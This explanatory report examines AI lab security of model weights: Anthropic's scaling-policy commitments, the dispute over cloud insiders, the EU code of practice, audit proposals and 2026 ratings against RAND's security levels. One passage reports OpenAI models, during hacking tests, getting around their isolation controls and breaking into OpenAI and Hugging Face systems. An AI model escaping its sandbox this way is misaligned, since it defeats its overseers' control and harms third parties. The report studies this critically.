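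The standard gave 5 to 10 percent as the expected share of employees working on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent roles". In a company of 1,000 people, reclassifying three of those roles would bring the figure below 5 percent, so it is weak evidence.

The company also listed several certificates for general information security and AI management, none of them for ASL-3. It said outside experts had audited an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. A table in the report matches measures to each of the standard's criteria.

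All of this is good evidence that Anthropic did a lot of work. It's much weaker evidence that the attackers on its list would fail, because the company didn't say how far its own testers got or how long a thief would need to copy the weights. In discussing misuse of the product, Anthropic said it believed it met the deployment standard. Its discussion of security instead lists things it still wanted to improve, including "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account would help thieves, but it also meant that anyone who doubted the claim had to argue from the policy's wording.

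### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably in breach of its security standard, which covers corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka argued that the weights can be no safer than those data centers. By his account, if a senior executive at one of the three companies told its corporate espionage team to take the weights, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could probably then copy the weights.

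His evidence was indirect, and he hadn't inspected anything himself. He inferred where the weights were from the regions where cloud customers could use Claude, and he thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras or reliable access logs at those sites. He also cited an Anthropic paper on protecting models on other people's machines, and noted that most of the protections it described were not standard practice in data centers. He didn't think Anthropic had been especially reckless, but it bothered him that its policy committed the company to one thing while it apparently did another.

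Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. When Habryka followed up by email, Clinton answered that the May 14 change addressed the concern by removing sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also argued publicly that this threat was out of scope.

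Clinton said publicly that Anthropic met the standard in the cloud, and wrote in an email that the standard didn't cover Habryka's scenario. Both claims could be true, but an outsider could check only the one about scope, so the argument turned to what counts as an "insider".

Habryka took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors as well. Karnofsky thought it naturally included people at partner companies with authorized access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka replied that this would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. It would also lead to absurd results, such as letting Anthropic send its weights to a rival's chief executive and call that person a high-level insider.

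Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed to the policy's wording, "access to systems that process model weights". A data center manager can have physical access to such a system without permission to read anything on it. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves, and said that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy used the other wording.

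That concession matters, because the exemption can't be both narrow and broad enough to cover Habryka's scenario.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Cloud staff who can reach the machines but may not read the weights | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access | Covered by the standard | Stop them from stealing the weights |
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights | Exempt | Nothing, but the standard leaves out perhaps thousands of people |
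| Anyone authorized to access the weights | Covered by the standard | Stop them from stealing the weights |

The last row shows Karnofsky's clarified position, under which Anthropic has to be able to stop most cloud staff from getting the weights out after all. He guessed that those staff would find it quite difficult, but said he wasn't personally confident of that.

Habryka had the better argument about the wording, because the footnote that defines insider risk is attached to the words "internal employees" and the policy deals with partners' data centers under a separate heading. But in May, Anthropic had said its partners must have "insider threat protections" of their own, so it did think of their staff as insiders of some kind. Another exemption might have served Anthropic better, though neither of its public replies relied on it. The standard excludes about ten non-state groups with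 state-level resources that can build attacks from unknown software flaws, and Google could plausibly be one of them. Habryka rejected this exemption, arguing that his scenario wouldn't require such an attack and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly stop at about ten. The first objection is weak, because the exemption depends on what a group can do, whatever method it uses, but the second is harder to answer.

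Karnofsky had the better argument about the danger. He was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, who couldn't direct an Amazon executive to steal the weights. A cloud company caught stealing from its own customer would also badly damage itself. Habryka himself estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that any of the three would try to steal a competitor's weights in this way within a year. Even if both men had accepted that figure, they couldn't have used it to decide whether Anthropic was "highly protected", because the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

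One commenter checked how RAND uses "insider" and found that the 2024 report describes a key goal of SL3 as reducing risks from insider threats "(e.g., company employees)". The commenter thought "e.g." implied that others could count too, but someone also noted that RAND almost always mentions only employees. The shared vocabulary didn't settle the point, even though it should help most in an argument like this one. RAND had no reason to define "insider" precisely, since nobody's compliance depended on the definition when it wrote the report.

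Whether Anthropic was in breach is unresolved because it depends on protections inside the data centers, which Habryka couldn't see and Clinton couldn't describe. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

### Version 3: plans and recommendations

During the dispute, Karnofsky also said that the policy's level of specific detail was "unlikely to be a good idea". Three months later, in February 2026, Anthropic removed much of that detail. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

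| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" |
| Help stronger groups make new types of such weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
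| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical AI development | Roughly RAND's SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

The protection against insiders in the last row is what Anthropic had removed from its own standard nine months earlier.

SL4 appears only in the industry column, which Anthropic says it can't commit to on its own. Even the recommendation is cautious, saying that adequate protection "would likely mean security roughly in line with" SL4, and RAND's definition of SL4 already contains "likely" and "most". SL4 may also be too low for Anthropic's aim. For automated research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that theft won't make even groups backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such states can mount the top-priority operations that RAND assigns to SL5.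 But RAND had judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so recommending it would have meant asking the industry for security that didn't exist.

Anthropic also stopped defining AI Safety Levels in advance for future models. It had found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should address. It put specific goals in a separate roadmap. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, the company said that missing those goals would "reflect poorly" on it but that they were not hard commitments.

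### Candor or retreat?

A sympathetic reader can see version 3 as overdue honesty. No lab could stop the strongest states, and a company that promises to will eventually have to break or reinterpret that promise. Habryka, a critic of the company, had long thought its security commitments "unrealistically aggressive". Under version 3, Anthropic can say that the world needs SL4 while admitting that it doesn't plan to get there alone. It also has to publish regular reports on its risks, including the ones it hasn't solved.

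Mowshowitz read the same document as a retreat. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that, for outsiders, the central point of the levels had been "to tie Anthropic's hands". The company would have to do what it had agreed to even when that became difficult, or admit that it hadn't. A "strong argument" can't constrain Anthropic in this way if Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He argued that even someone who trusts Anthropic to judge itself would have to trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to judge themselves too, and he doesn't trust them to do so.

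He goes too far when he says that nothing in version 3 is a commitment. Anthropic committed to publishing the risk reports and to keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones. It also said it would delay development if it had a clear lead and couldn't make a strong case for safety. But that last commitment doesn't apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

The change to Anthropic's security commitments above ASL-3 is better read as a retreat. Anthropic could always have kept its original promise by not training or deploying the model, and the promise was meant for cases where a safeguard proved infeasible. The policy also explains the change mainly as a response to competition, not infeasibility. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world might be less safe. That may well be correct, but it is still a reason for no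 longer accepting a constraint. RAND's judgment about SL5 can't justify dropping a commitment that would have required no more than SL4.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. By version 3.4, in July 2026, it had rewritten both thresholds that it pairs with SL4 but kept the recommendation. The threshold for AI research now applies if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's progress matches that pace, so the SL4 recommendation may already apply to current models.

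### What the 2026 risk reports add

The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. The company still described its ASL-3 weights as protected against most non-state attackers, including corporate espionage. It still excluded insiders who have access to "systems that process model weights" or can request it, the phrase that Karnofsky had been unable to explain, and it still didn't say whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders. It said more directly that defending against states and sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In May 2025 Anthropic had said it left insiders out because they hardly affected the risk, and now it was also saying that it couldn't stop them.

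The second report followed in August and ran to 186 pages. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. It expected protection to get harder for three reasons. AI models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. As the company closes off other ways of copying a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The company also keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity, a concern similar to Habryka's.

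The August report lists the same ten security controls as February's. They may have become stronger since, but outsiders can't tell. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), complained that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3". But he welcomed the report's level of detail and said Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

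The most useful of these disclosures concerns the other half of ASL-3, the protections against misuse. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Starting in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, those filters were off for all traffic from outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put this ahead of everything else in the report. According to ai.rud.is, the gap lasted until April 2026 and involved around 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

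No weights were at risk, but the episode shows the limits of trusting a company's own assessment. For eleven months Anthropic believed, and told the public, that it had a protection in place. In February 2026, with the filters still off for the contractors, it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it revised that rating to "low". An error like this doesn't require anyone to lie, because a company with thousands of systems can easily be wrong about one of them.

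### Who decides?

RAND could leave "likely" and "insider" vague because its readers were free to use their own judgment, but Anthropic couldn't do so for long once a model's release depended on those terms. In practice, Anthropic decided whether cloud staff were insiders and whether 100 new controls amounted to being "highly protected". Version 3.4 gives "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee.

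Mowshowitz expects such calls to depend more on the company's view of the risk than on the text. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks Anthropic or any other leading lab will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model seems dangerous without crossing one, he thinks they will act anyway. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies he discusses, with sensible release decisions so far. But the original promise was supposed to reduce the need for good judgment by the people in charge.

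The current policy gives outsiders a limited role. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but Anthropic says this review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". Outside experts may also read a risk report without most of its redactions and comment publicly on its reasoning. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request such a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't do so for the August report. Even a reviewer who read every page would be judging Anthropic's description of its security, and someone would have to test the systems to find out whether that description is true.

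An assessor with access to the cloud contracts and data centers could have answered Habryka in November 2025 without publishing anything a thief could use. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky pointed to anyone outside the company who had that job.

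## The European code of practice and outside audits: levels in rules

The European Union came close to making SL3 an official minimum for the most capable AI models. Two drafts of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice named the level. The final text, from July 2025, leaves it out and has each company state which attackers it means to stop.

The code is voluntary and offers companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the article containing this requirement doesn't define "adequate". The independent experts who led the code's drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the final text.

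### Four versions in eight months

The first draft of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice listed the choice of cybersecurity standards as an open question. Respondents asked for something more concrete, so the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters wrote that they expected feedback on this choice. Some respondents found the measures too prescriptive. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept SL3 but turned the required measures into examples.

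| Version | Security target | Listed measures | Outside security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | No level | Suggestions | One of the suggestions |
| Second draft, December 2024 | SL3; SL4 or above encouraged for companies that expect attacks by states | Mandatory for signatories | "Frequent", by an accredited third party |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least SL3 "or equivalent"; SL4 for companies that foresee OC4 attackers | Examples | An example, "as necessary" |
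| Final text, July 2025 | Attackers named by the company | Mandatory, unless an alternative achieves the same objective | If the company's own expertise is inadequate |

In RAND's report, a level's "benchmark" is its list of measures. The second draft's list for SL3 was different and much shorter, so a company could have completed one list without completing the other. RAND's list allows up to 20 people to copy the weights, while the draft only called for limiting the number of people with direct access. The draft also included confidential computing "once available and practical", which RAND doesn't ask for until SL4.

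The third draft avoided this problem by referring to RAND's "security goal". That is close to how the levels' defenders want people to use them, but the draft also made the goal a minimum. It also went beyond SL3 by requiring companies to work toward and implement SL4 security if they could "reasonably foresee" threats from OC4 attackers. OC4 covers standard operations by state hackers, which a leading lab could hardly claim not to foresee. More than a year later, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer could yet stop states with novel attacks, so some companies would probably have fallen short of this clause as soon as it took effect.

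That may be one reason the level disappeared, though the chairs didn't say so. In their statement on the final text, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but not RAND.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the third draft, shows how companies might have used the level. Its imaginary developer promises to meet the "RAND SL3 security goal" before building a model that can carry out state-quality cyberattacks, and promises "RAND SL3 standards" for a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. METR probably meant the same thing by both phrases, though a goal and a standard are different. For models that substantially automate AI research, the template specifies SL4 or higher but acknowledges that such measures "have not yet been developed".

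After the final code came out, METR (2025) revised the template. The summary no longer mentions SL3 and says security measures must be designed to "protect against threat actors", which would fit any level from SL1 up.

### What the code lost with the number

Under the final text, a company must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The company must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

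This has advantages over a fixed level. A company whose model could soon automate AI research should aim higher than SL3, and under the final text it can't cite an official level as a reason to stop there. The rule also doesn't depend on a report that a private American organization may revise. The code exempts models less capable than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.

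Readers can still compare companies that publish their goals. The bigger loss is that the final text sets no clear minimum for those goals. The second draft specified "highly motivated and well-resourced" non-state attackers, but the final text requires only that the goal include some kind of non-state attacker, which could be a criminal with $1,000 or a syndicate with $1 million.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, excludes the best-placed insiders from the threats it covers. A critic could have argued under the third draft that this exclusion fell short of SL3, but under the final text would have to argue that the security goal is too weak for the risks of that particular model. Whether the goal fits the model's risks is a better question, but answering it takes much more knowledge of the model and the company.

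The regulator is better placed to answer it than the public. Companies have to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them, and explain how their measures meet the Security Goal. RAND's report still appears here as an example of guidance a company might compare itself with. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and recall them on August 2, 2026.

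Using those powers well requires people who can tell a good security argument from a bad one. The chairs thought the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They made the shortage matter more by replacing a security level with an argument. While a junior official can check whether a company claims SL3, judging whether it has named the right attackers and could stop them takes an experienced security engineer.

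### Twenty-five objectives

The final code's security appendix lists 25 objectives and pairs each with one or more measures. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorized copying of weights to unmanaged devices, and its measures are access controls and alerts when someone tries to copy them. A company may use a different measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its report to the AI Office.

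This design is better than a bare list because a security chief who thinks a listed measure is useless can see its purpose and propose an alternative. But a busy company will usually follow the list, since that takes less work than defending an exception. Most of the measures are sensible basics, such as encryption and background checks, so following the list does harm mainly if the company stops there.

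The second draft of the code set a target of 100 percent for the share of model weight copies under the required protections. The third draft removed several percentage targets for model testing because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that companies could meet them without serving their purpose. The security chapter no longer had any percentage targets either.

Another weakness is that the list stays the same whatever the company's security goal is. If one lab plans to defend against criminal gangs and ordinary employees, and a second lab adds foreign intelligence agencies, both start from the same 25 objectives. The second lab will need much more, such as shielded rooms and several independent layers of defense, but the appendix doesn't mention them. RAND's lists have faults too, but they get longer as the attacker gets stronger.

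A lab could truthfully report using a measure listed in the code even if that measure failed. For example, the code recommends sandboxes, which are isolated environments, to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a recent incident during internal tests of its models' hacking abilities, which the company ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

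The code asks companies to test their defenses, including with frequent simulated attacks, but its requirement for outside review is weaker than the second draft's. A company needs outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a large lab's security team is unlikely to call its own expertise inadequate.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what is expected of AI developers worldwide. A country that copied the final text would get a duty to name attackers and a list of basic measures, but no minimum level of protection and no firm requirement for outside checks.

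### RAND's own study of enforcement

RAND has also studied how a government could make AI companies improve their security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American compliance systems from fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that such systems depend on a capable organization to run them, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, more companies had gaps in their security.

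They then compared four approaches for AI. The ratings below are the researchers' judgments. The researchers scored how well each approach limits the burden on industry, but the ratings here describe the burden itself, so a high score appears as a low burden.

| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress requires them for high-risk developers; a new institute inspects and penalizes | High | High | Heavy |
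| Approval for federal use | Companies that want government business meet the requirements | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies join voluntarily and then have to comply or lose the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and get intelligence, testing and advice | Low | Low | Light |

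Voluntary systems have to keep their requirements mild enough that companies will join, so they are a poor way to impose SL4 or SL5, where the measures are expensive and slow down research. A federal contract gives companies a reason to accept stricter requirements, but only if they want the contract. Mitch and colleagues say strict government standards may be warranted if decision-makers think AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and lighter approaches if they take a more measured view.

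Their summary doesn't mention SL1 to SL5. For the mandatory approach, it suggests requirements informed by future NIST standards, with "nation-state threat actor protection goals". The team had easy access to Nevo, the levels' main author, who advised on the study's scope, but its summary still doesn't propose that Congress enact them. This supports the claim that the levels are mainly a reference. A government that followed the advice would choose which attackers to stop and then have its own experts write the rules. But its goals would look a lot like SL4 or SL5, and people who knew RAND's scale would probably call them that.

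The European system combines mandatory standards with self-regulation. The law requires adequate security and the Commission can punish a company that doesn't provide it, but each company sets its own security goal. By RAND's criteria, the system is weakest on verification, because the AI Office mostly receives a company's description of its own security. In the mandatory American version, government hackers would test the systems and inspectors would visit in person.

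### Grading the check

A security level doesn't show who checked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The audits would cover theft of model weights, misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, and social harms such as addiction.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors have more access to confidential information, trust the company's statements less and look at the organization as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company,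 but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

Suppose a lab announces that it has reached SL3 and that only 18 people can copy its weights, which is within RAND's limit of 20. If nobody has checked, the announcement reflects only what the lab believes. Auditors with internal access could read the permission records, interview staff and look for forgotten copies. They might find that 30 administrators at a cloud provider can also copy the weights. If the lab then removed those permissions and the auditors confirmed SL3, customers would have a much better reason to believe the same label.

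Invented numbers can illustrate how much an audit might add to a lab's own claim. Suppose 40 of 100 labs meet SL3. All 40 claim to meet it, as do 30 of the others, mostly in good faith. Careful auditors examine these 70 labs and confirm 36 of the 40 that meet SL3, but also mistakenly confirm 6 of the 30 that don't. Careless auditors confirm the same 36, but also 24 of the 30 that don't meet it.

| What a customer knows about a lab | Labs in this group | Share that meet SL3 |
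|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40% |
| The lab claims SL3 | 70 | 57% |
| Careful auditors confirmed it | 42 | 86% |
| Careless auditors confirmed it | 60 | 60% |

Audits are very useful here when done carefully, but otherwise they are barely better than the lab's word. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and suggest several protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

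They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days. Automatic monitoring would check for changes in a system's settings between audits, and might have caught Anthropic's disabled bioweapon filters well before eleven months had passed.

Better access doesn't settle what SL3 means, however. In the example, the auditors first have to decide whether cloud administrators count toward the limit of 20, whether a lab that skips honeypots can still pass, and how often an attack may succeed before "likely" no longer applies. Two honest firms could answer differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same lab. To make their verdicts comparable, someone would have to set precise definitions, which would turn SL3 into the kind of standard RAND said it wasn't writing.

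A second scale also gives people more numbers to confuse. SL3 is a RAND security level, ASL-3 is Anthropic's own set of safeguards, and AAL-3 is a kind of audit that nobody can yet perform. Anyone who reports an audit should say in words which attacker it covered, what access the auditor had, and the date.

### An American proposal for official hazard levels

In the United States, companies could hire auditors before there are common rules to audit against. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. But until common rules exist, auditors can only check a company against its own policy or against criteria they choose themselves. RAND's SL3 is an obvious choice for those criteria because it is public and security staff already know it.

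A proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would give the government a much larger role. It calls for official hazard levels for AI, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write them, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

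These levels would grade models by danger and set safeguards for each grade, whereas RAND grades the protection and doesn't specify which models need it. The two could be combined, with a high hazard level requiring something like SL4. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal compares them to federal examiners at large banks and nuclear plants, and to Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories to watch the work. Examiners like these might have settled the dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers.

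Companies now support at least part of this. OpenAI has asked governments to enact safety and security requirements and to support independent assessments, though it didn't ask for official levels in that appeal.

The six-month deadline looks optimistic for security against states, where RAND's experts disagreed most. Anyone writing an official list would still have to choose among their views, and once examiners enforced it, a company that disagreed could no longer treat it as advice.

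## The December 2026 ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI: a level used as a grade

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Two people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper the rating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters said it could not independently verify the story. At the time, the United States had no official list of security requirements for AI companies and no examiners to enforce one.

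Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has looked into security at both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 was itself well below what a company needs against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security did not match what they say about the dangers of AI. Mehta quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

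Anthropic disputed how the story characterized the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal reports no reply from OpenAI about its rating and no statement from RAND. In a separate policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control, so it agrees with Neuberger at least in principle.

### Grading a company from outside

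Anthropic's objection matters more for some parts of the rating than for others. Outsiders can conclude that Anthropic is below SL4 without access to its systems, because it conceded in its August risk report that no leading developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. That concession also largely supports Rosen's claim about Anthropic, since SL3 is meant to stop insiders.

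Anthropic's remark about leading developers includes OpenAI, but that is a competitor's opinion. A break-in reported in September is stronger evidence. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) adds that they did it as part of a bug-hunting program. If three people can get in, a criminal syndicate like RAND's OC3 attacker, with ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million, probably can too. But getting into a company is only a step toward its weights, which may have several more layers of protection.

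Inside access matters most for the narrower question of whether a lab is at level 3 or just short of it. An outsider can't find a copy of the weights that someone forgot to delete, or count the people who could make one. RAND may have missed good controls that Anthropic keeps quiet about, which is presumably what Anthropic meant, but it could just as easily have missed weaknesses. The public learned that Anthropic had switched off its bioweapon filters for contractors only because the company disclosed it. The lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low.

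"Just below" is also hard to interpret, because RAND's scale has no distances between levels. It could mean that a lab keeps out criminal gangs but not dishonest employees, which would be a serious gap. It could also mean that the lab has skipped a few listed measures, such as the honeypots that many of RAND's experts consider ineffective. The phrase covers two companies, so one of them might be at level 3 and the other below it. Rosen's statement puts both below level 3, but "not even fully" doesn't specify how far below.

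### Had anything changed since the summer?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, had sounded slightly more favorable than the December ratings. It described the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent to" SL3, citing RAND's definition of the level but no assessment that had placed any company there.

The commentary does cite some evidence of security above SL3. Anthropic allowed only approved programs to run, which the commentary counts as an SL4 measure. It also limited outgoing data, but through its network rather than through hardware, which SL4 calls for. OpenAI showed signs of taking similar steps, though less detail is public.

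The same commentary also contains evidence to the contrary. In March 2026 Anthropic prematurely revealed information about its Mythos Preview model through a misconfigured publishing system and accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. None of these incidents involved a reported theft of weights, but the commentary treats Anthropic's recent lapses as proof of "a low baseline security posture". "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 is a generous label for a company with a low baseline and a few SL4 measures, because an attacker can bypass the strong measures and exploit the weak spots.

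The table adds Thiergart's estimate from 2025.

| Date | Estimate | Companies | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3 | Most leading labs | Thiergart's own judgment |
| Mid-2026 | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 | Frontier AI companies in general | No assessment cited |
| December 2026 | At or just below SL3 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unpublished assessments, made from outside according to Anthropic |

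These estimates cover different companies and come from different people, so they can't show that the labs climbed to SL3 and then slipped back a little, even though a graph of them would look that way.

Protection may well have changed. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs were recruiting from US intelligence, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. Experienced people should make a lab harder to steal from, but they need time to have an effect. Attackers were improving too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A lab therefore has to keep improving just to stay at the same level. Nobody outside the labs can say whether the labs' improvements or the attackers' had the greater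 effect.

The evidence certainly changed between June and December. Anthropic's August report came after the commentary, and Hacktron's break-in became public in September. In October, outside testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, by exploiting flaws at third parties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest of the recent hacks. If the weaknesses behind these break-ins already existed in June, an assessor would have had good reason to lower a lab's grade in December even if its security had not changed.

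The assessors may have described the same thing in different words. If a lab has 95 percent of what SL3 calls for, one person could correctly call it broadly equivalent to SL3, another just below SL3, and a third not fully at SL3.

Assessors can also disagree by chance. Suppose a lab is so close to the SL3 threshold that any careful assessor is equally likely to rate it SL3 or just below. Two assessors working independently would then disagree half the time. A quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), the first would rate the lab SL3 and the second just below, and readers would mistake the difference for a decline.

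Different wording is enough to explain the gap between the summer and December, without assuming that security got worse. But the potential harm from a theft had grown. Two days before the story, the US National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. That is a reason for the companies to aim for a higher level, but it doesn't affect which level they have reached.

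### What an assessment would have to publish

A reader could separate these explanations with a few more facts about each assessment.

| What the assessor would publish | What readers could then work out |
|---|---|
| The dates of the work | Whether a known incident or repair came before or after it |
| The systems covered, including those of cloud providers | Whether two ratings are about the same thing |
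| Whether SL3 means RAND's goal or its list, and how missing measures count | Whether two assessors applied the same standard |
| What the assessors could see and what they tested | How easily they could have missed a strength or a weakness |
| Separate results for criminal gangs and for insiders | What "just below" means |
| Changes since the same team's last assessment | Whether protection improved or got worse |

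The last row would help most. One team that used the same method twice, six months apart, could tell us much more about a trend than two teams that each did one assessment. It would still have to say whether a weakness it found only the second time was new or had already existed the first time.

Most of this is possible without showing thieves which weaknesses to exploit. Anthropic has already said that its own defenses against insiders are weak, though a company might reasonably object to publishing that. The assessor could keep the details of each weakness private and describe in general terms what it had withheld.

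METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a template for a security assessment, though it covers AI agents that might act against their developers' wishes rather than theft. METR gives the assessment dates, February 16 to March 16, and names the four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both accepted a published outside assessment with stated terms of access. A security assessment would need access to more sensitive systems, but it could state its terms in the same way.

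### How level 3 became "required"

The description of the rating changed as other outlets repeated it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) called RAND's framework "widely accepted standards" and left out Anthropic's reply. The framework is well known in the field, but "accepted" overstates its standing because RAND's own experts disagreed about the upper levels and few companies' policies use the numbers.

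RAND's levels describe how well a system protects model weights, so a low level and a warning that state hackers could steal the models are largely the same finding. EconoTimes also said that the level applied to the labs and the warning to their AI systems, a distinction RAND doesn't make.

The Israeli news site ynet changed a different detail. Its article *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes the assessments as new ones carried out at the two companies, which readers could easily take to mean that assessors had gone inside, the point Anthropic disputed. ynet also wrote that the companies could cope with routine cyberattacks. SL3 requires considerably more, such as withstanding a months-long attack by a criminal syndicate.

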